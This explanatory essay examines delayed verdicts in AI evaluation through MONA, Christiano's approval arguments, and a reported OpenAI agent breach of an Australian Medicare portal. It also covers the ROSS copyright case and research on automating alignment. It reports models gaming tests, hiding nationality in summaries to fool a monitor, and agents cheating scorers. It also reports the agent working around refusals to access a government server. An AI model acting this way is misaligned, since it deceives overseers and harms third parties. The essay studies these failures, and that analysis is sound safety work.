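Christiano has acknowledged what his approval-directed agents give up. In an online discussion, he compared two ways of training an AI system to write software. In the first, the overseer judges the code without running it, by reading it and asking the system to explain its choices. In the second, the overseer runs the code, sees how much computing power it uses and finds out what users say in the first hour. Christiano said that running an engineer's code is extremely helpful, and that it helps more as the engineer gets better and the overseer becomes less able to follow the reasoning. He therefore feared that developers would often feel pressure to use outcomes.

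Training on the first hour's results also rewards a system for making that hour look good. It might alter the logs or fake the user reports. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that this becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly today's methods.

Christiano was more worried about an obvious fix, in which a developer discovers the tampering weeks later and trains the model on those cases as examples of what not to do. The model might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that someone would notice within weeks. In the second case, the late feedback would have trained a model with short-term aims to plan further ahead. His correspondent replied that at least some tampering would slip through and hurt the companies responsible, giving them good reason to act. Christiano agreed that things might well work out, but thought companies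 could usually train away the visible failures without removing the cause.

The developer gives up less by not training on the tutoring plan's results than by refusing to run code, because the plan would take three years. Approval therefore looks best in fields where outcomes take longest to arrive. Unfortunately, overseers also get the least practice in those fields, because they rarely find out which of their judgements were wrong.

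### MONA, an experiment with approval

Five years after the exchange with Ngo, Shah was the senior author of the most direct test of these ideas. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, described a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise

immediate score + expected total of all later scores

while MONA trains it to maximise

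immediate score + overseer's approval

Here approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the chances of later success. The model can still learn actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer could see why they would help. It isn't rewarded for using the first step to secretly prepare for cheating at the second.

The Google DeepMind team compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with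 MONA sorted the list. It scored lower in training but higher on high-quality hidden tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team had rigged the data so that the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was

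0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored well above that, and the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise because the model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the team changed only her nationality to English, the model wrote a new summary that stressed how little she had left over.

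The third setting was a small grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole. It could score higher by using a box to block the camera that ended the game, then pushing both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a program that already did the task properly, and added random errors to imitate a fallible overseer. When the approval was accurate, the program could solve the task without cheating by looking just one step ahead. It had to look further ahead to do well when the approval was less accurate, but it cheated again if it looked too far ahead.

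These tests are small. The language models took only two steps, and the team had told the programming model to write bad code so that training would have something to improve. In one loan experiment, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results hardly changed. The loan test is therefore good evidence that short-sighted training removes a reason to cheat, but weak evidence that an overseer's approval can guide a model through difficult work. The team also tried auctions between two models, but ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion, so the auctions couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

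Heath's later preprint, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduces the grid experiment and tries replacing the calculated approval with approval that software has learned. That is closer to real use, although the grid is still far simpler than a school system.

### How approval lets outcomes back in

One result from the loan experiment bears directly on slow verdicts. The cheating returned when the team replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with a trial run. A separate, unchanging copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision was used as the summary's approval. The model cheated by learning to write summaries whose tone steered the other copy. This is close to what Ngo had predicted for overseers who look at results before giving approval.

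Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from the safest, which depend least on outcomes, to the least safe. Applied to the tutoring plan, their ranking looks like this:

| Basis of approval | What the ministry would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the job | Approve only steps the official could build on personally | Excludes anything beyond the official's own ability |
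| How useful the step seems if the AI system continues | Let the official judge whether the step will help | The official may misjudge it |
| A stronger predictor's forecast | Ask a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without noticing that it comes from cheating |
| What happens when the overseer finishes the job | Let the official complete the reform, in a simulator or for real | The AI system can steer the official |
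| What happens when the AI system finishes it in a simulator | Simulate the whole reform | The AI system can exploit anything the simulator gets wrong |
| What happens when the AI system finishes it for real | Wait for the results | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. Approval can also take time. They suggest that an overseer could commission an entire research project before rating an action, provided the rating doesn't use the action's actual result.

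### What the restriction costs

In AlphaGo's second game against Lee, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who later called it brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems, where developers can mostly still detect and correct cheating.

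A system trained with MONA can still do better than one that copies its overseer. The team proved that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, the trained system will score at least as well as the expert. It can compare more actions than the expert would have considered, although it still relies on the expert's estimate of what follows each one. If the estimates are those of a perfect player, the system will also play perfectly, but nobody can supply such estimates for school reform.

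Approving proposals in advance also takes up the overseer's time. Suppose the AI system has spent a month on the tutoring plan and now proposes asking colleges how many trainee teachers leave in their second term. That might be the most useful next step or a waste of a week. To tell which, the official needs to know much of what the system learned during the month. And since the system is trained to propose whatever the official will rate highly, the official has to rate the most useful proposal above hundreds of others that are reasonable but would achieve less.

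MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. A model that writes the whole tutoring plan and then submits it for approval has taken only one step. If it learns to describe the supply of tutors in a reassuring but untrue way, MONA will reinforce that just as ordinary training would. The developer can ask for the plan in pieces small enough for the official to judge accurately, but must then know how small those pieces need to be.

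### Approving what has worked before

Old verdicts can help here. MONA's rule is that approval must not depend on the results of the action under review. The official is still free to look up what happened to earlier tutoring schemes. Suppose 28 out of 40 raised reading scores. A simple formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next one will succeed:

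(successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = 29 / 42 ≈ 69%

The official can use this number without understanding why tutoring works. Doctors had seen aspirin work, so they were right to prescribe it for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation.

A reader asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't approve an action simply because it had gone well in the past. Christiano thought that overseers who approve only what they understand will reject many good actions, and that developers who use such overseers will fall behind those who don't. But he also thought that overseers who accept "well it worked, didn't it?" are relying on a record that may mislead them in ways the agent knows about and they don't.

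Christiano gave the example of an AI system that protects its owner from attack and earns a reward whenever no attack seems to have happened. If the system undermined the owner's means of detecting attacks, it would earn the reward every time, and in the records this would look like the best defence anyone had found.

The reader replied that people could make this mistake without any AI. Someone with an unreliable attack detector might try several defences, find one that happened to fool the detector, and keep using it. Christiano had said earlier that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why they work, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. But he conceded that overseers have to rely on arguments from past success, so the danger remains even when approval uses no hindsight about the action itself.

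The exception for powerful searches seems to matter most. Suppose one defence in a thousand fools the detector without stopping any attacks. A person who tries five defences has about a 0.5% chance of trying one of these, while a model that tries 5,000 has a 99.3% chance, and training will then favour what it found. As with surrogates, a record that is reliable for human work can fail once a model has learned to produce entries for it. The 40 tutoring schemes are fairly safe evidence because their designers weren't searching thousands of variations for the one that would look best in the archive. A record of plans by AI systems trained on that archive would deserve less trust.

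Christiano also noted that the agent can use old cases better than the overseer can. Training has adjusted the agent's parameters to patterns in all of its data, while the overseer makes each decision without that training. Giving the overseer the same archive helps, but a person may not find everything in it that the model found. A forecasting model trained on past cases could narrow the gap, and Ought describes a cautious way to use one for business decisions. People first select the actions they approve of in advance, and the predictor chooses only among those. If the predictor is wrong, the ministry still gets a plan that its own experts considered sound.

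### Actions without a record

This depends on having past cases that resemble the plan. For a teaching method that nobody has tried, Laplace's formula gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50%, which reflects only the lack of data. Even if the new method would work 85% of the time, an official who always approves the plan with the best record will choose tutoring, at 69%, every year, so the new method will never be tried.

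Experts can do somewhat better than the formula by reasoning from related cases. A new way of teaching reading still involves six-year-olds and a school day of a certain length, and officials know a lot about both. But more original ideas have less in common with past cases, and many people hope that advanced AI will contribute original ideas. AlphaGo's developers could safely let it play a move that experts disliked, because they would know the result within hours and a defeat would have harmed nobody.

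When a plan is unfamiliar, the official can still approve a trial of it in a few schools. Ministries have run many trials, including trials of bad ideas, and they know roughly what one costs and how much harm it can do. The official can therefore judge the trial reliably in advance, but will have to wait three years to find out whether the method works.

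## Does a verdict that comes after release still count as evaluation?

The AI system that proposed the new teaching method will probably be out of service by the time the ministry's trial shows whether the method works. People could reasonably disagree about whether the result still counts as an evaluation of the system's work.

Some would say a verdict after release still counts, because institutions eventually correct their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed to travel through. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give it up. Others would say that an evaluation has to come before the decision it serves, so a later result is only history. A middle position is that a late verdict can't improve a decision already made,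 but can show which evaluators and procedures to trust next time.

Which of these is right depends on the decision being made. For an AI system, the main decisions are how to train it, whether to release it, whether to keep using it, how to compensate anyone it harms, and whom to ask about the next system.

### What waiting is worth

A verdict that takes years comes too late to train the model that did the work, but it can help a successor if the developer turns any failure it reveals into a quick test.

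The developer has more choice about release, because it could hold the system back until the verdict arrives. Suppose that releasing a system is worth 10 units a year, that there is a 5% chance it has a hidden fault, and that a sure verdict takes five years. Waiting costs five years of benefits, or 50. It saves the expected harm, which is the chance of a fault multiplied by the harm the fault would do in those five years:

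- if the harm is 500, waiting saves 0.05 × 500 = 25, so the developer should release now
- if the harm is 2,000, waiting saves 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, so the developer should wait

The two options are equal when the harm is 50 / 0.05 = 1,000. A rule against acting before the verdict would therefore be a mistake in the first case, even though the verdict is certain to be correct.

Developers can also release a system in stages or recall it. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over the five years, in proportion to the number of users, and that a year of use has an 80% chance of exposing any fault. The developer then recalls a system that it knows to be faulty. The table gives the expected benefit minus the expected harm over five years:

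| Policy | If the harm is 500 | If the harm is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, with no recall | 25 | −50 |
| Wait five years | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, and recall after a year if a fault appears | 39.4 | 12.4 |
| Release to a tenth of users for a year, then to everyone unless a fault appears | 34.9 | 21.4 |

The last figure combines the first year with the four that follow. In the first year, a tenth of the users bring a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 0.05 × 40 = 2. There is a 4% chance that the developer then recalls the system, so the expected benefit over the next four years is 0.96 × 40 = 38.4. There is also a 1% chance that the fault exists but has escaped notice, which adds an expected harm of 0.01 × 1,600 = 16. The total is 1 − 2 + 38.4 − 16 = 21.4.

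With recall available, waiting is no longer the best policy, even for the more harmful fault. But this depends heavily on the 80% chance that the small release exposes the fault. If the harm is 2,000 and that chance is below about 53%, waiting is better than releasing in stages. If the fault appears only when everyone is using the system, the small release cannot expose it, and the expected result is −41, almost as bad as releasing to everyone with no recall. A recall is also useless if all the harm happens on the first day.

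Somebody also has to estimate the 5% before release, without the verdict. If the harm is 2,000 and recall is impossible, a developer who puts the chance of a fault at 2% should release immediately, and one who puts it at 3% should wait. The calculation shows how much a verdict would be worth, but the decision still depends on an evaluator's judgement before release.

### Keeping a system in use

A recall requires somebody to notice the fault. While evaluating an unreleased model in June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the portal's server without a password and read parts of the internal program files. OpenAI found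 no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government released in November:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
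| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The finding came too late to stop the agent, but the agency could still close the portal before somebody else used the same weakness. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI didn't tell the agency until 83 of them had passed. Once staff saw the email, they needed about four days to confirm the problem and act. Nearly all of this delay was avoidable, unlike the wait for the pupils' earnings.

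The case also shows why we shouldn't assume that institutions will eventually find their mistakes. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach only because it had started searching its records after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. By October, it was spending more than $500,000 a day on that search and had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Services Australia had no reason to ask for such a search because it didn't know anything had happened.

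Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. That is reassuring, but both companies searched their own records.

The late discovery changed how OpenAI runs its evaluations. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that OpenAI was then able to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The middle position predicts this kind of improvement, since the evaluators now have a better procedure than they had in June. However, one quick warning doesn't show that the alarm catches most breaches.

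Albanese said the investigation would also ask why Australian government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to move to a better-protected one.

The model had internet access during its evaluation, so it could have done harm before release. A developer's promise to withhold a system until it passes its tests therefore doesn't rule out harm during testing, and the developer needs some assurance about the system before the tests begin.

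### Paying for the harm

Compensation is the decision that can best wait, because a court can order payment years after the harm. But the party that has to pay may have stopped operating by then, as happened in the first American appeal over AI training.

ROSS Intelligence sold a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor prepared about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with four to six relevant opinions. The contractor wrote the questions using headnotes, short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its rival service, Westlaw. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. That December, ROSS Intelligence told customers in its *Announcement* (2020) that the service would close on 31 January 2021 because the lawsuit was expensive and had prevented the company from raising more money.

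The court took much longer. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas largely declined to decide the case without a trial. On 11 February 2025 he decided much of it in Thomson Reuters' favour, after concluding that he had been wrong about how much creativity goes into a headnote. He held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. A federal appeals court upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the case now goes back to the lower court for a trial on the remaining issues and damages.

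The appeal ruling therefore came five years and eight months after the search engine disappeared. It was too late to affect how ROSS trained or released its product, and the product was no longer in use. The ruling may lead to damages, but ROSS said in 2020 that it was running out of money, and the insurance it mentioned was for its legal costs. A ruling in ROSS's favour would have been just as late, since the company couldn't have won back the customers it had sent to its competitors.

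The court decided whether ROSS had obtained its training material lawfully, not whether the search engine found the right cases. Lawyers also disagree about whether the judges got the law right. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect a form of words if the idea can be expressed in very few ways. The appeal court had found that the points of law in the headnotes could be expressed in many ways.

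A verdict on one company's training can still inform how other companies train their systems, although in this case it took six years and the technology has changed a good deal since. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the decision covers a product that found existing text, and leaves open whether developers may use copyrighted works to train systems that write new text. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a commentary for the Copyright Alliance, argues that developers of such systems have reason for concern anyway.

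### Whether the threat of a ruling works sooner

Courts can also influence a developer before they rule. A company that expects to pay for any harm its system causes has a reason to be careful before releasing it, however long a case would take.

Suppose a precaution costs 8 and reduces the chance of a hidden fault from 5% to 1%. If the fault would do harm of 500, the precaution saves 0.04 × 500 = 20, so it is well worth taking. A developer sure to pay for all the harm would take it. But suppose there is only a 60% chance that the victims trace the harm to the developer, and a 60% chance that they then win. The precaution now saves the developer

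20 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2

which is less than its cost. If the payment is also six years away, and the developer values money a year from now at 10% less than money today in the usual compound way (dividing by 1.1 for each year), the saving falls to about 4.1. Liability still gives the developer a reason to take care, but a much weaker one than the harm would justify. The reason is weaker again for a small company, which can't pay out more than it owns.

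These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the cost of being sued, which was decisive for ROSS. The lawsuit closed the company more than four years before a judge decided that it had broken the law, so the threat of a ruling clearly affected its conduct. But the lawsuit would have cost about as much if ROSS had done nothing wrong. When a threat closes lawful and unlawful businesses alike, other developers learn to avoid rich opponents rather than copyright infringement.

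Larger developers can afford to fight such cases, and some have also bought licences. *Thomson Reuters Wins Major AI Copyright Case* (Crouse, 2025) noted that some media companies had already made deals with AI developers while the lawsuits against others were undecided. The developers may have feared losing in court, but a licence may also give them cleaner or more recent text, so it's hard to say how many of the deals would have happened without the lawsuits.

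OpenAI also changed its behaviour after the Medicare breach before any legal ruling. The Australian government is still considering whether the breach broke the law. Public criticism and the prospect of new regulation seem more likely causes of the change than expected damages, which probably mattered little because ministers described the impact as minor.

Liability could make late verdicts rarer. A developer that searches its old records may find breaches it would have to pay for, whereas if it doesn't search, it can truthfully say it knows of none. Kwon explained OpenAI's slow notification differently, saying that staff wanted to understand the facts first. Either way, a legal duty to report incidents promptly would help, particularly if the penalty for silence were larger than the penalty for the breach. The Australian government is considering a reporting duty, and OpenAI told the committee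 it would welcome one.

### When the first mistake may be the last

So far the harm has been small enough for people to learn from it, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with cases where it might not be. They consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on *alignment*, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At each stage, human researchers and the current agent work out how to make the next agent safe. They then produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the new agent, which helps assess its successor.

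Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks the safe feedback loops that corrected physicists' belief in the aether, because researchers might learn that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a dangerous agent. In terms of the earlier sum, the harm could be enormous, sudden and irreversible, so the agents doing alignment research would have to do it well the first time.

They also explain how an assessment could be badly wrong even if no single study contains an error. Suppose ten studies look for signs of scheming in an agent and find none. Each study relies on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the study would catch a scheming agent half the time, and if it is false, never. None of the studies ever gives a false alarm. A reader who starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not should end up at

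- about 0.6%, if each study relies on a separate assumption
- about 17%, if all ten rely on the same one

A reader who doesn't realise that the studies share an assumption will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for research by AI agents, because copies of the same model have the same training and probably make the same mistakes.

One possible remedy is to train the agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the *true task* is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the *training proxy*, which is easy to score, is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts these results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent has learned to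 predict unreliable tests, and nobody can check how well it does the true task without already having a way to judge such experiments.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a single number. "Normal science", such as biology, relies on experiments and mathematics, and scientists have a fairly good record of judging it. People can judge what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking and arguing, and they often go on disagreeing. He believes much alignment research is normal science, citing the MONA experiments on approval as one example. Such work even has an advantage over biology, because researchers can experiment on a model as fast as computers allow.

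Carlsmith accepts that some of the work is conceptual, including part of any argument that a system is safe to release. He also accepts that a developer who gets this argument wrong might not have another chance. He would automate the experimental research first, then use a great deal of it to test ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach the same results with the model's help.

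The two sides therefore differ mainly over how far to trust the experimental part. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that current kinds of experiments are the main thing needed to build AI researchers as good as the best human ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that experiments involve many judgements about which behaviours to look for and what a result implies, and that reviewers can get these wrong without finding out.

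### What quick feedback has achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a recent study partly from Anthropic, gives some evidence for Carlsmith's view. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem at once. For up to 48 hours, they read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small model with each one for about half an hour, and received a score for each.

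Each problem had three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 would have achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The team then combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the root. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by raising one easy measurement and ignoring the others. This is a sensible defence against the problem with surrogates.

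For all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

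Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea for each problem after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

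A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reports came from an agent caught cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

These are good results for problems that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues claim no more than that. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that their findings may not apply to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also expect feedback to slow down. A half-hour experiment is enough to study a model that flatters its users, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for several days.

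Detecting rare failures also takes many attempts. If an agent breaks into a website once in every 10,000 tasks, testers must watch about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. A developer with enough computers can run those tasks at the same time, so rarity mostly makes testing more expensive. But if each task takes a week, the result takes a week no matter how many computers the developer has, and capability research with quicker tests may move ahead in the meantime.

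Late verdicts can inform quick tests. Someone usually has to see a failure before anyone can write a test for it, and some failures first appear in real use. Chen and colleagues suggest building software that takes a few examples of a new failure and produces a realistic test for it. The Medicare breach could be one such example, because the agent received several refusals and looked for a way around them. OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach, but a test based on it could produce a result for the next model before release.

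### Choosing the next evaluators

Old verdicts can also help test the people and procedures that judge AI work. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research projects that ended after an agent's knowledge cutoff. Researchers would give the agent the notes, code and interim documents from part of a project, then compare what it did next with what the human team did.

Researchers could use the same projects to compare methods of review. Several teams of non-experts would each try to solve a problem that has already been solved, using agents and checking their work in a different way. The known answer would show which teams had been misled. The backtests used past cases to train forecasting models, while this experiment would use them to choose a review procedure. That procedure could stay in use for several generations of models, so even a verdict that took five years might arrive in time to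 improve it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some of these tests on weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because more projects have finished since then. But people can judge a weak model's work more easily, so a method that catches its mistakes may miss those of a stronger model. A completed project also shows only how the method handles problems humans have managed to solve.

A record of releases could also show whether an evaluator's estimates are accurate. Suppose an evaluator gave each of 40 systems a 5% chance of a hidden fault, and six proved faulty within five years. If the estimates were right and the faults independent, there was only about a 1.4% chance of six or more faulty systems. The true rate looks closer to 15%. With a harm of 500, the expected harm from each release was then about 75 instead of 25. That exceeds the loss of 50 from waiting, so waiting would have been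 the better choice. It is too late to change the decision for those 40 systems, but the developer can give less weight to the evaluator's future estimates.

The record will be one-sided because a system the evaluator blocked, like a plan nobody tried, has no outcome. Where the possible harm is small, developers could learn more by giving a few doubtful systems a limited release.
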